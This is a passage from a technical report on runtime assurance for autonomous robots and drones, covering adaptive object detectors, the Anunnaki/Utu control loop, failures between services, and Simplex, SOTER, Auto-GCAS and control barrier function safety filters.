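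In simulated fog, adaptation raised the average AP across classes from 56.1 to 57.6, while training on correctly labelled fog data gave 60.8. For people, adaptation raised AP from 52.7 to 53.8 and labelled training gave 57.1, so adaptation achieved only about a quarter of the gain from labelled training. The unadapted detector scored higher than all the earlier adaptation methods in the comparison, most of which used older detectors. Using a stronger detector may therefore be more worthwhile than adaptation.

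Adaptation also poses a serious safety problem because the network can reinforce its own mistakes. If it misses a worker in the fog, the copy trains on a picture in which the worker counts as background. Abedi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give doubtful labels less weight, but a missed worker may have no label at all. Adaptation also soon replaces much of the approved network. After 1,000 pictures, or 100 seconds at ten frames a second, the original weights make up only 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% of the mixture, so test results and oracles for the original may no longer apply. On a construction site, it would be safer to save the difficult pictures, have people label them and retrain the detector in the workshop.

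### Checks before a replacement enters service

A replacement should beat the default in its target condition and also reach a minimum recall there. Langford's procedure draws both test and retraining contexts from Enki's archive, so engineers should also test on contexts that the model has never trained on and, above all, on real pictures. They should also compare the two models worker by worker. Suppose the default finds 140 of 200 workers in dust and the dust model finds 170. The dust model might have found 38 workers that the default missed but missed eight that the default found. If those eight were all close to the rover, the dust model could be more dangerous than the default.

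Testing a replacement outside its target condition is just as important, because false alarms and misclassified weather will cause the rover to use it there. A default and three replacements, each tested in clear air, three difficult conditions and the three pairs of those conditions, give 4 × 7 = 28 results. A very low score, like the 11.4 in fog above, means the rover must not use that model unless the monitor can reliably rule out that condition. Each replacement also needs its own oracle.

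The switch itself needs testing too. Langford describes three general ways to change a running system, which could work like this on the rover:

| Type of change | What the rover would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | Change models between two frames | Both models must already be in memory |
| Guided | Slow down or stop, then change models | Lost time |
| Overlap | Run both models briefly and treat anything either one reports as an object | Twice the computation and more false detections |

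The dissertation describes a model manager that swaps models, but it reports no test of a swap, and in its worked example a human operator takes over the rover in dim light. Engineers should therefore measure the longest gap in detections during a swap. If loading a model takes two seconds, a rover moving at 0.3 m/s travels 0.6 m without detections, and a drone moving at 10 m/s travels 20 m. Engineers should also check that the planner still accounts for a worker whom the old model detected just before the swap.

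At the edge of a dust cloud, the rover might switch between its default model and its dust model every few frames. To prevent this, it could switch to the dust model after three degraded frames but return to the default only after five seconds of clear ones. Engineers should also deliberately make a replacement model fail to load and confirm that the rover stops.

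## Building the control loop from replaceable services

The rover also needs software that connects the oracle, the goal model and the replacement detectors, decides when to act, and sends the commands. In the Michigan State frameworks, the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge) does this. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary control software, reads the robot's messages, and changes a setting or a mode only when a requirement fails.

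In Anunnaki, each part of the loop is a microservice, a small independent program with a fixed interface for messages. Langford calls the five services that form the loop Utu. The oracles and the model manager run next to them:

| Service | Job |
|---|---|
| Behaviour oracle | Predicts from each picture how well the detector will work |
| Utu Monitor | Listens to the robot's messages and passes on the values that the goal model uses |
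| Utu Knowledge Manager | Stores the goals, the tactics and the latest values |
| Utu Analyse | Evaluates the goal model and finds tactics that match the situation |
| Utu Plan | Chooses one tactic and translates it into messages for this robot |
| Utu Execute | Sends those messages |
| Model manager | Puts a different detector into use when a tactic requests it |

### One picture's path through the loop

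Suppose the rover is driving itself when dust drifts in front of the camera.

1. The camera publishes a picture, and both the detector and the oracle receive it.
2. The oracle publishes a description of the dust and a category, which changes from 0 (little impact) to 1 (degraded).
3. The Monitor forwards the category to the Knowledge Manager, at a frequency that the engineers have set.
4. The Knowledge Manager detects the change and sends the goal model and all the current values to Analyse.
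5. Analyse inserts the values into the goal model and finds that the top goal no longer holds. It passes every tactic with a matching precondition to Plan.
6. Plan keeps the tactic with the highest priority and translates its actions.
7. Execute sends the resulting messages, and the rover changes its mode.

If the top goal still held at step 5, the loop would do nothing more until another value changed.

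Each step adds some delay, and the forwarding frequency can easily account for most of it. Suppose the next picture arrives within 67 ms, the oracle needs 100 ms, and Analyse, Plan and Execute together need 50 ms:

| Forwarding frequency | Longest wait to forward | Longest total delay | Distance at 0.4 m/s | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | 500 ms | 717 ms | 0.29 m | 7.2 m |
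| 20 per second | 50 ms | 267 ms | 0.11 m | 2.7 m |

A slow rover can tolerate either setting, but the configured delay would make a drone flying at 10 m/s travel an extra 4.5 m. Engineers should therefore recalculate the delay when they move Utu to a different machine.

### Goal models that name their own data

In Anunnaki, engineers specify which messages the Monitor listens to by attaching a message channel to an agent in the goal model. An agent is the component responsible for a requirement. In Langford's rover model, the oracle is agent A4, and its channel is `/utu/oracle/output`. Utu finds the agents mentioned in the goals and subscribes to their channels.

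This makes some changes easy. For example, to make a drone land when the wind gets too strong, engineers add an agent with the wind sensor's channel, a goal that the wind stays below 8 m/s, and a tactic for landing. Then they restart the Utu services with the new files. The flight software doesn't need to change if it already publishes the wind speed and accepts a request to land.

AC-ROS kept the channel names in a separate table, which linked, for example, `rover.power` to the ROS topic `charge_percent`. Anunnaki's version is simpler to set up because one file contains everything, but engineers have to edit the goal model for each new robot.

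Text files also make mistakes easy. ROS lets a program subscribe to a channel that no program publishes to, so if a channel name is misspelt, no messages arrive and ROS reports no error. Utu should therefore not start until every channel in the goal model has delivered at least one message containing the expected values. A wrong number is harder to catch. If someone types a speed limit of 2.0 instead of 0.2, the software does not need rebuilding, so any tests that run during a rebuild will not run. Goal and tactic files need the same review and testing as program code.

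### Choosing one tactic

An adaptation tactic is a stored response with a precondition, a list of actions and a postcondition that describes the expected result. In MoDALAS, the tactic for a degraded detector sets cautious limits on obstacle distance and speed, and its postcondition is that both limits hold. The tactic's actions are not specific to any robot. On the EvoRally rover, the planning step translates them into the path planner settings `min_obstacle_dist` and `max_vel_x`.

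When several tactics match, Utu chooses by a priority ranking that engineers fix in advance. If the top tactic doesn't work, for example because the path planner doesn't act on the request, its precondition still matches at the next evaluation and Utu chooses it again. Engineers can keep this from repeating forever by giving each tactic a deadline. If the requirement is still broken after one second, the loop moves to a stronger tactic, and the last one in the list stops the rover.

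MoDALAS also allowed a tactic's priority to change depending on whether the goal model was satisfied after the tactic ran. This could help the rover drop a tactic that never works, but it may also move the stop tactic to the top of the ranking, because a stationary rover meets every speed limit and stopping therefore nearly always succeeds. A fixed ranking with deadlines is easier to test.

NASA's ICAROUS-2, a software architecture for small drones, ranks problems by urgency instead. Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues, in *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, divide its programs into conflict monitors, conflict resolvers, mission programs and a decision maker, which exchange messages over a shared software bus. A conflict is an approaching violation, such as entering a no-fly zone. Each monitor describes its conflicts by severity, time until the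 violation and point of no return, and the decision maker uses these descriptions to put them in order. Suppose a drone has two conflicts at once:

| Conflict | Time until violation | Time the manoeuvre takes | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly zone | 8 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| Other aircraft | 10 s | 8 s | 2 s |

The drone would reach the no-fly zone sooner, but it has to respond to the other aircraft first. A fixed ranking would produce this order only if it put traffic at the top, and it would then be wrong whenever the drone had to respond to the no-fly zone first.

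If the drone resolves conflicts one at a time, a turn away from the other aircraft may lead it straight into the no-fly zone. ICAROUS-2 therefore distinguishes tactical from strategic resolutions. A tactical resolution is a simple manoeuvre that is guaranteed to prevent one conflict but may leave others unresolved. A strategic resolution can account for several conflicts, for example by planning a new route around both the aircraft and the zone. The decision maker ignores the mission programs until all conflicts are over, so a program tracking a target cannot steer the drone back into danger.

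A behaviour tree can also set the order of responses. Vanderbilt University describes a 2021 design by Stojcsics and colleagues that uses one to manage faults in a simulated underwater vehicle. Its decision logic has adjustable thresholds for how many faults to cover and how much risk to accept. This reduces false alarms, for which Utu uses the oracle and the limits in the goal model.

### Waiting for a safe moment

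Some changes are dangerous unless the system is in a state where it can change safely, called a quiescent state. In Langford's example for MoDALAS, a rover should not halt in the middle of a high-speed turn. Similarly, AC-ROS might slow a robot down before changing how it detects obstacles. Langford's account of Utu doesn't include a step for reaching a quiescent state, so engineers who build the loop from it have to add one.

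Waiting is also risky because the original problem continues. If the detector is compromised, a rover that waits for a straight piece of road is driving without reliable detection. Usually, the rover can start braking gently at once and delay only the risky part of the response, such as loading another detector. Each tactic should specify what it waits for, how long it may wait and what happens when the time runs out. For example, a detector swap could wait up to two seconds for the speed to fall below 0.1 m/s, with a full stop if it doesn't.

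Utu should also recheck the precondition just before it acts. If the dust has cleared during the wait, changing detectors may do more harm than good. If the dust has thickened, the rover may need to stop instead of slowing down.

### The fail-safe tactic and its wrong postcondition

Langford prints one complete tactic for Utu, together with the goal model it belongs to. In outline, the model works like this:

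```
G1 holds if at least one of these holds:
    G2: the mode is manual
    G3: all of the following
        - the mode is automatic
        - the lights and buzzer match whether a person is detected
        - if the oracle's category is above 0, the mode is manual
        - two components send messages often enough,
          and there are few collisions
```

The tactic's precondition is that G3 is false. Its actions switch the rover to manual mode and email the user. Its postcondition is that G3 is true.

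The actions cannot produce that result, because G3 requires automatic mode and the tactic has just selected manual. No action could make G3 true while the dust lasts, because with a category above 0, G3 requires the rover to be in both modes at once. The tactic still works in practice, since manual mode satisfies G2 and therefore G1. The postcondition should have named G1 or G2, and the example probably just contains a slip.

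It is harmless only as long as no service relies on it. Langford does not assign any Utu service to check postconditions. If engineers added the deadline suggested above, the loop would register the fail-safe tactic as failed every time and move on to a stronger response. MoDALAS also used postconditions to select tactics. A loop that did the same with this file could select the fail-safe tactic to restore automatic driving.

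A short program can find such errors without a rover by trying every combination of values. The model has two modes, a buzzer that is on or off, lights that are yellow, green or another colour, a person who is or is not detected, and three categories. The two message rates and the number of collisions can each be acceptable or not. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations:

| Rover's mode | Combinations | G1 holds | G1 fails | G1 holds after the tactic | G3 holds after the tactic |
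|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 288 | 288 | 0 | – | – |
| Automatic | 288 | 3 | 285 | 285 | 0 |

The wrong postcondition is easy to see in the last column. The table also shows how broad the precondition is. In 93 of the 285 failing combinations, the oracle reports no problem with the detector, and in some of these the only fault is the colour of the lights.

This could matter when a person walks into view. The rover must then change its lights from green to yellow and sound the buzzer. If the detection reaches the Knowledge Manager before the new light colour does, G3 is false for an instant. Any change triggers an evaluation, so Utu could hand the rover over to an operator just as someone steps in front of it. Publishing all three values in one message would prevent this. Requiring the violation to last for half a second would also prevent it, as long as that rule applied only to the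 lights and buzzer.

Trying every combination does not reveal what the model leaves out. G2 checks that the mode is manual but not that anyone has taken the controls. Once the mode changes, G1 holds even if the operator is away, the camera has failed and the rover is still moving. The printed file also has smaller faults. The email's sender and recipient appear to be swapped, and an unclosed comment would make an XML parser reject the whole file. Loading every tactic file on a test computer would catch the unclosed comment, and sending a real email would catch the swapped addresses.

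A safer version for a ground rover could look like this:

```
when:    G1 is false
do:      set the maximum speed to 0
         request manual mode
         notify the operator
expect:  speed is 0 and mode is manual within 1 second
if not:  cut power to the motors
then:    stay at speed 0 until the operator confirms control
```

Cutting power to the motors would crash a drone in flight, so its last resort would have to be a landing or a hover that does not depend on the failed component. A drone could reuse the goal model with new channel names, but not the tactic of cutting power.

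### Replaceable parts and safe combinations

In Langford's design, any program that follows the interface can replace an oracle or a Utu service, even if it runs on another computer or is written in another programming language. This is an advantage, and Langford and colleagues cite modularity and reuse as guiding principles. But the interface specifies only the form of the messages, so two services can exchange valid messages and still interpret them differently.

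The model manager is an example, because each detector needs its own oracle. Suppose dust arrives and a tactic switches to the dust model but leaves the default model's oracle running. The new detector works well, but the oracle keeps publishing category 1, the goal model stays false, and the fail-safe tactic soon takes over. The opposite error, which is more dangerous, occurs when the air clears and the old oracle publishes category 0 although the weaker dust model is still running. A tactic that changes the detector must therefore also change the oracle, and Utu should ignore categories until both changes are complete.

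A project at Vanderbilt University contains two more examples, although Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) do not present them as failures. Their paper, *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, describes the ALC toolchain, a set of tools for designing, training and testing systems with learned components. Engineers draw the system as blocks whose ports each accept only one type of message, and a block can have several interchangeable implementations. In the main demonstration, a simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipeline. Its path planner has two implementations, a conventional algorithm and a neural network that uses camera images.

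Both planners fit the same ports, but the conventional one gets the pipeline's true position from the simulator. This makes it a good source of training data for the network, which is how the group used it, but it could not serve as a backup at sea, where the true position is unavailable. The typed ports would not show this limitation, because the position is an input to the algorithm and not part of the heading it sends.

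In the other example, the planner sends the heading as a direction in three dimensions, but the controller keeps the vehicle at a fixed depth and discards the vertical part. This is fine for a flat seabed. If engineers later installed a planner that climbed over obstacles, the controller would accept its messages because they had the right type, but the vehicle would not climb. Testing the new planner on its own would not show the problem.

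ICAROUS-2 has stronger evidence for its individual parts. Balachandran and colleagues report that most of its core algorithms have machine-checked proofs, including the one that decides whether a point lies inside a no-fly zone. The language used for the decision logic also has formal semantics. The proofs depend on assumptions about the drone and its surroundings, so testing can focus on whether those assumptions are realistic. For example, a correct algorithm can still give the wrong answer if the drone's position estimate is off by 10 m.

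The architecture also needs a monitor and a matching resolver for each new hazard. It covers no-fly zones, other aircraft and departures from the flight plan, but not a neural network that misses people in camera images. An oracle could monitor for that failure, but it would be of little use without a resolver that can choose a safe action when the drone's vision fails. Proofs about the individual parts are not enough to show that the whole combination stays within its limits, which usually also requires a much simpler backup.

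### Failures between services

**Conflicting tactics.** MoDALAS restores the rover's earlier settings when a problem ends. With a single oracle for all conditions, this is fairly simple. Anunnaki allows a separate oracle for each condition, so two tactics can be active at the same time. Suppose each tactic saves the speed limit it finds and puts it back afterwards:

| Time | Event | What the tactic does | Maximum speed |
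|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Clear view | – | 0.3 m/s |
| 10 s | Dust arrives | Saves 0.3, sets 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| 20 s | Sun blinds the camera | Saves 0.2, sets 0 | 0 m/s |
| 30 s | Dust clears | Restores 0.3 | 0.3 m/s |
| 40 s | Sun moves behind a cloud | Restores 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |

From 30 to 40 seconds, the rover may drive at full speed with a blinded camera. Afterwards it stays slow for no reason. Langford does not say how overlapping tactics would restore their settings, but a simple solution is for Utu to keep a list of active tactics and always apply the lowest speed and the largest distance among them. To check this, engineers should test every pair of tactics that change the same setting, using every combination of starting and ending order. Eight such tactics make 28 pairs, or 112 short tests, which a simulator can run overnight.

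Conflicts are harder to resolve when they come from separate control loops. Langford suggests adding a cybersecurity loop next to Utu and leaves conflicts between their tactics to future research. If the cybersecurity loop detected a possible attack on the radio link, it might block remote commands just as Utu handed the rover to a remote operator, leaving nobody in control. Until there is a better answer, one program should set the final speed, and a request to stop should always override any other request.

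A message can be correct when one program creates it but out of date by the time another uses it. Suppose the camera takes 15 pictures a second but the oracle can process only five. If up to ten pictures wait in a queue that discards the oldest, the picture at the front is already about 0.67 seconds old. Processing takes another 0.2 seconds, so the oracle's category describes what the camera saw about 0.87 seconds earlier. A queue with room for only one picture cuts the delay to about 0.27 seconds. The shorter queue has no drawback, because the oracle would have skipped most of the pictures anyway.

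Each category should include the time its picture was taken, and Utu should treat any category older than a set limit as missing. Engineers can test this by delaying the oracle's messages by one second. The rover should slow down or stop, even if every delayed message reports a clear view.

Requiring several clear frames before returning to normal, as with the replacement detectors, reduces repeated switching caused by a flickering monitor. It does not help when the rover's own motion causes the problem. On dry ground, a rover might raise enough dust at 0.3 m/s to degrade its detector. It slows to 0.2 m/s, the dust settles, and the tactic ends, so the rover speeds up and raises dust again. Requiring more clear frames only slows this cycle. A drone that stirs up dust as it descends could repeatedly climb and descend for the same reason.

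Utu can stop this cycle by counting how often each tactic starts. If the same tactic starts three times in ten minutes, it should remain active until a person resets it. Testing this requires a rover, or a simulator in which driving raises dust. Recorded pictures cannot show the cycle because the rover's response does not change them.

**Shared computing limits.** Services that meet their deadlines separately may miss them together. Suppose a processor handles the detector and the oracles in turn, the detector takes 40 ms per picture and each oracle takes 20 ms. At 15 pictures a second, there are 67 ms for each picture:

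| Services running | Time per picture | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and one oracle | 60 ms | 15 (limited by the camera) |
| Detector and two oracles | 80 ms | 12.5 |
| Detector and three oracles | 100 ms | 10 |

Adding an oracle for rain could therefore slow down the detector even in dry weather. If this made either of the two message rates in Langford's goal model too low, the rover would switch to manual mode for a reason unrelated to the weather.

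The services can run on separate computers, which avoids this problem. Vanderbilt University also describes a resource manager for a small robot car that moves tasks to nearby computers when the car's own computer is too limited. However, the monitor then depends on the network, and the steel frames and moving trucks on a construction site can interfere with radio signals. Engineers should test the system by running every service at once, including the detector swap, for a full working shift. They should record the longest delay as well as the average, and repeat the test with the network disconnected.

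Langford's goal model sets a minimum message rate for two agents, A2 and A3, but not for A4, the oracle that acts as the monitor. If the oracle crashed in clear air, the last value in the Knowledge Manager would be category 0. If dust then arrived, nothing would update that value, so the goal model would still be satisfied and the operator's screen would still show the top goal in green.

Adding a minimum rate for A4 may not be enough, because Utu evaluates the goal model when a value changes, and a crashed program does not send new values. The rule works only if Utu recalculates the rate on a timer. AC-ROS evaluated its model at regular intervals as well as after a violation, and Utu should do the same.

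The services that form the loop can crash too. Going by the published design, these are the likely effects if nothing else is watching them:

| Service that crashes | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Behaviour oracle | Utu keeps using the last category |
| Monitor | All values freeze, and the goal model keeps its last result |
| Knowledge Manager or Analyse | Nobody evaluates the goals |
| Plan or Execute | Utu finds the violation but sends no command |
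| Model manager | The old detector stays in use after a request to replace it |

In each case, the rover could keep driving. The most reliable protection is to have the rover's motor controller stop the rover if it receives no message from Execute for half a second. The controller should run separately from all these services. Execute sends it a short message ten times a second, but only if every other service has recently confirmed that it is working. Engineers can test this by shutting down each service in turn while the rover drives at full speed in an empty area. They should also freeze each service without closing it, because the operating system can still list a frozen program as running.

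### Recording which combinations work

Every replacement creates a new combination of parts, and a good test result for one combination is only weak evidence about the others. Four detectors, three oracles and two path planners can form 24 combinations. Anunnaki makes the parts easy to change but does not track which evidence still applies after a change.

The ALC toolchain is stronger here. Before each experiment, engineers select one implementation for every block, and the tools store this selection with the results. The record of a trained network lists every data file used in its training. If engineers continued training an earlier network, the new record also includes the earlier one. In the assurance case, a claim can link to the component it concerns and to the test data that supports it. The underwater vehicle's assurance case had about 100 blocks, so updating these links by hand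 would have been tedious and unreliable.

The toolchain is mainly for use before deployment and Anunnaki mainly for use during operation, so a project could use both. If engineers install a new oracle, the links in the assurance case still lead to test drives that used the old one. The rover can detect the untested combination if it carries a list of the version combinations that have passed their tests. At start-up, it compares the version of every service, goal file and tactic file with the list and stays parked if there is no match. The model manager should use the same list during operation and should not load a detector without its own oracle.

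## Enforcing safety limits with a backup controller or filter

The control loop acts only when its measurements show a broken requirement. If the oracle wrongly reports a clear view, the goal model appears satisfied and the rover keeps driving. Runtime assurance adds a layer that checks whether the robot can still avoid breaking a safety limit, and overrides the command while there is still time. This layer does not need to recognise the network's mistakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between the main controller and the machine. The filter treats the main controller as a black box, so engineers can retrain a network without repeating the safety proof.

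The guarantee from a backup controller or filter is strong, but it covers only limits that engineers can express through measured values, such as distance, speed or battery charge, and it holds only while those measurements are right. With this method, engineers can prove that a rover will never drive into a wall at a known position, but not that it will never hit a worker its sensors did not detect.

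### Safe states and stopping distance

A vehicle can satisfy a safety limit now and still be certain to break it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which no driver could stop in time. They define the constraint set as the states that satisfy the limit now, and the safe set as the states from which a controller can keep satisfying it forever. A filter has to keep the robot in the safe set, because once the robot leaves it, no command can prevent the violation.

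For a vehicle driving straight at a fixed obstacle, the boundary of the safe set is the stopping distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and b the braking deceleration. Suppose a larger construction rover travels at 3 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and has a delay of 0.25 s. It covers 0.75 m during the delay and 1.125 m while braking, so it needs 1.875 m to stop. If the software takes a further 0.3 s to confirm an alarm, the rover covers another 0.9 m and needs 2.775 m in total.

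| Speed | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total | Total with 0.3 s to confirm an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.125 m | 0.375 m | 0.675 m |
| 3 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.125 m | 1.875 m | 2.775 m |
| 6 m/s | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 6.0 m | 7.8 m |

Engineers should choose the braking figure as carefully as the delay. If wet clay halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², the total stopping distance at 3 m/s rises from 1.875 m to 3.0 m. They should use the weakest braking they measure on the site with the rover fully loaded.

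### The Simplex architecture

According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, which switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, normally drives the robot. A simpler backup controller can keep the robot safe but may be slow or only able to stop it. A decision module switches to the backup while recovery is still possible.

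Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built this design into a programming framework for robots. Their decision module runs every Δ seconds and follows this rule:

```
if the backup is in control
        and the robot is in the inner safe set:
    switch to the advanced controller
else if the advanced controller is in control
        and some sequence of commands could take the robot
        out of the safe set within 2Δ:
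    switch to the backup
else:
    change nothing
```

The rule covers the next 2Δ because up to Δ can pass before the next check, and up to another Δ before the backup next runs. If Δ is 0.1 s, these two waits can take 0.2 s of the rover's 0.25 s delay, leaving 0.05 s for the brakes to engage.

The decision module has to consider every command the advanced controller could send, including full acceleration. A rover travelling at 1 m/s needs 0.375 m to stop if its speed stays constant until the brakes engage. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² during that delay, it may reach 1.5 m/s and need 0.59 m in total. The stopping distance of 1.875 m at 3 m/s is correct only if the motor controller prevents the rover from going any faster.

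The safety proof is an induction. It shows that one of two statements is true at every moment. Either the backup is in control and the robot is in the safe set, or the advanced controller is in control and nothing it does can take the robot out of the safe set within Δ. SOTER starts with the backup in control, so the claim holds at the beginning if the robot starts in a safe state. At each check, there are four possibilities:

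- **The backup stays in control.** It keeps the robot in the safe set, because engineers have verified that it does.
- **The advanced controller takes over.** The robot is in the inner safe set, from which no command can lead out of the safe set within 2Δ. The claim therefore holds until the next check.
- **The advanced controller stays in control.** The decision module has just confirmed that no command can lead out of the safe set within 2Δ.
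- **The backup takes over.** The previous check left a margin of 2Δ, and at most Δ has passed since then. The backup runs within the remaining Δ, while the robot is still in the safe set.

The claim is true at the start and every check preserves it, so it always holds, however good or bad the advanced controller is. Even a network that always sends the worst possible command cannot take the robot out of the safe set.

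### What the proof assumes

Each step of the induction relies on conditions that a real site can break:

| Assumption | How it could fail on the rover |
|---|---|
| The robot starts in a safe state | The software restarts while the rover is rolling towards a truck |
| Position and speed measurements stay within known error limits | The wheels slip and the measured speed is too low |
| The vehicle model covers the worst case | Wet clay makes the brakes weaker than in the tests |
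| The backup can keep the robot in the safe set from anywhere in it | The brakes cannot hold the rover on a steep ramp |
| The decision module and the backup run on time | Another program occupies the processor |
| Every command passes through the switch and stays in the assumed range | A maintenance tool sends commands directly to the motors |
| The obstacles are known and behave as assumed | A truck reverses towards the rover |

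The last row can greatly change the required distance. At 3 m/s the rover takes 1 s to stop, including the delay. A truck reversing towards it at 2 m/s covers 2 m in that time, so the rover needs 3.875 m instead of 1.875 m. The truck could also hit the rover after the rover has stopped. Engineers can often prove only that the rover will be stationary if a moving obstacle hits it.

A designer can also easily define the safe set too loosely. Desai and colleagues describe the safe region for their drone as all the space not occupied by obstacles. Taken literally, this breaks the assumption about the backup, because it counts a drone as safe when it is flying at full speed toward a wall 10 cm away and no controller can stop it in time. The definition has to account for speed as well as position. Their battery rule handles the equivalent problem correctly by making the drone land when its charge,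 minus the most it could use in 2Δ, is less than the charge needed to land from its maximum height.

Verifying the backup in advance can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In the general approach described by Hobbs and colleagues, the backup proposes a complete path to a safe state, and the software checks the path before relying on it. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the robot follows the last one that passed the check. On the rover, each path could end with a full stop. Because the software checks each path, even a neural network can serve as the backup, although the check still needs a correct vehicle model and correct obstacle positions.

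### Combining modules in SOTER

A drone has to avoid obstacles and land before its battery runs out. Desai and colleagues give each task its own module, with an advanced controller, a backup and a decision module. They prove that if every module satisfies the conditions above and no two modules control the same output, all the safety claims hold at the same time. Adding another module cannot introduce a case that the existing proofs left out, because each proof already allows for any behaviour by the rest of the system.

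The dust and glare tactics described earlier would not qualify, because both set the same speed limit. Modules with separate outputs can still conflict, so each module's proof has to cover the effects of the others. The battery module, for example, must keep enough charge for landing even if the obstacle module slows the drone down on the way. Sometimes one module can meet its guarantee only if another switches to its backup at the same time. Desai and colleagues leave such coordinated switching to future work.

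They tested the framework on a surveillance drone with three modules, which protected its route planning, low-level flight control and battery. The obstacles were stationary and mapped in advance, there was no wind, and they assumed the position estimates were accurate within known bounds. They put bugs into the route planner so that some routes crossed obstacles.

The drone took an average of 10 seconds to complete one short course with only the advanced controller, which could cause collisions. It took 24 seconds with only the backup and 14 seconds with SOTER, which switched between the two and so avoided most of the delay of flying cautiously throughout.

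The longer test covered 104 hours and about 1,505 km of simulated flight. The advanced controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. Backups took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the backup did not run soon enough for the drone to recover.

These crashes happened when the proof's timing assumption did not hold, so they do not contradict the proof, but they show that it guarantees little on a computer that cannot meet its deadlines. The group used ordinary operating-system timers. They believe that a real-time operating system, which is designed to run programs by fixed deadlines, could prevent such crashes, but they did not report repeating the test on one. They also flew the software on a real 3DR Iris drone but gave no separate crash or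 takeover counts for those flights. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later implemented the framework on ROS (*SOTER on ROS*, 2020) and tested it in simulation on several robots carrying out surveillance together.

### Auto-GCAS

The US Air Force has used the same principle on F-16 fighters since 2014, in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto-GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the aircraft up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

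Here the pilot is the advanced controller, and the roll and 5 g pull-up is the backup. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account by Shapiro, says that the system compares this path with an onboard terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, then returns it once the aircraft is clear.

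Engineers had to decide how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began to recover at the limit of their comfort. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an F-16 covers about 300 m in that time.

The requirements for Auto-GCAS are, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. For the same reason, Auto-GCAS does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Not acting makes sense when there is normally a conscious pilot on board, but a rover without a driver should slow down or stop when it loses a measurement it needs.

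The evidence for automatic ground collision avoidance is unusually good for a runtime assurance system. Shapiro reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would probably be below about 0.2%. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) report in *Responsible (use of) AI* that the system had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by late 2023, but these counts leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, though this is the developer's own figure.

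Auto-GCAS is strong evidence that a simple backup can protect against an unreliable controller. It is much weaker evidence for a rover that finds obstacles with a neural network, because Auto-GCAS avoids terrain, which does not move and is already on the aircraft's map. The Air Force developed a separate system to avoid other aircraft.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex backup on a rover might apply full braking each time it takes over. Hobbs and colleagues warn that abrupt switching can wear out equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene gradually instead. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state at least one available command u satisfies:

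ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. With this choice, h can fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. If h starts at a positive value h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the main controller sent:

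minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the desired command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies it. For example, if a drone's planner commands 3 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways, but a mast ahead limits the forward speed to 2 m/s, the filter reduces the forward speed to 2 m/s and keeps the sideways speed at 1 m/s.

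For the rover, the command is an acceleration, and braking is a negative one. Since a command takes effect after 0.25 s, the filter first predicts the distance d and speed v at that time. It then uses h = d − v²/8, which is the distance left over after braking at 4 m/s². An acceleration of u changes h at the rate ḣ = −v − (v/4)u. With v = 3 m/s and γ = 1 per second, the inequality becomes:

u ≤ (h − 3) / 0.75

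The table shows the result at several distances, with the rover travelling at 3 m/s in each case and a planner that wants to keep that speed:

| Distance now | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter's command | Command with a switch to full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.375 m | 4.5 m | +2 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 4.875 m | 3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.375 m | 1.5 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | 0 |
| 2.625 m | 0.75 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² | 0 |
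| 1.875 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

The filter starts braking earlier and more gently than the switch, and both reach full braking at 1.875 m. A larger γ makes the filter act later, and with γ = 4 it would not start braking until h fell to 0.75 m.

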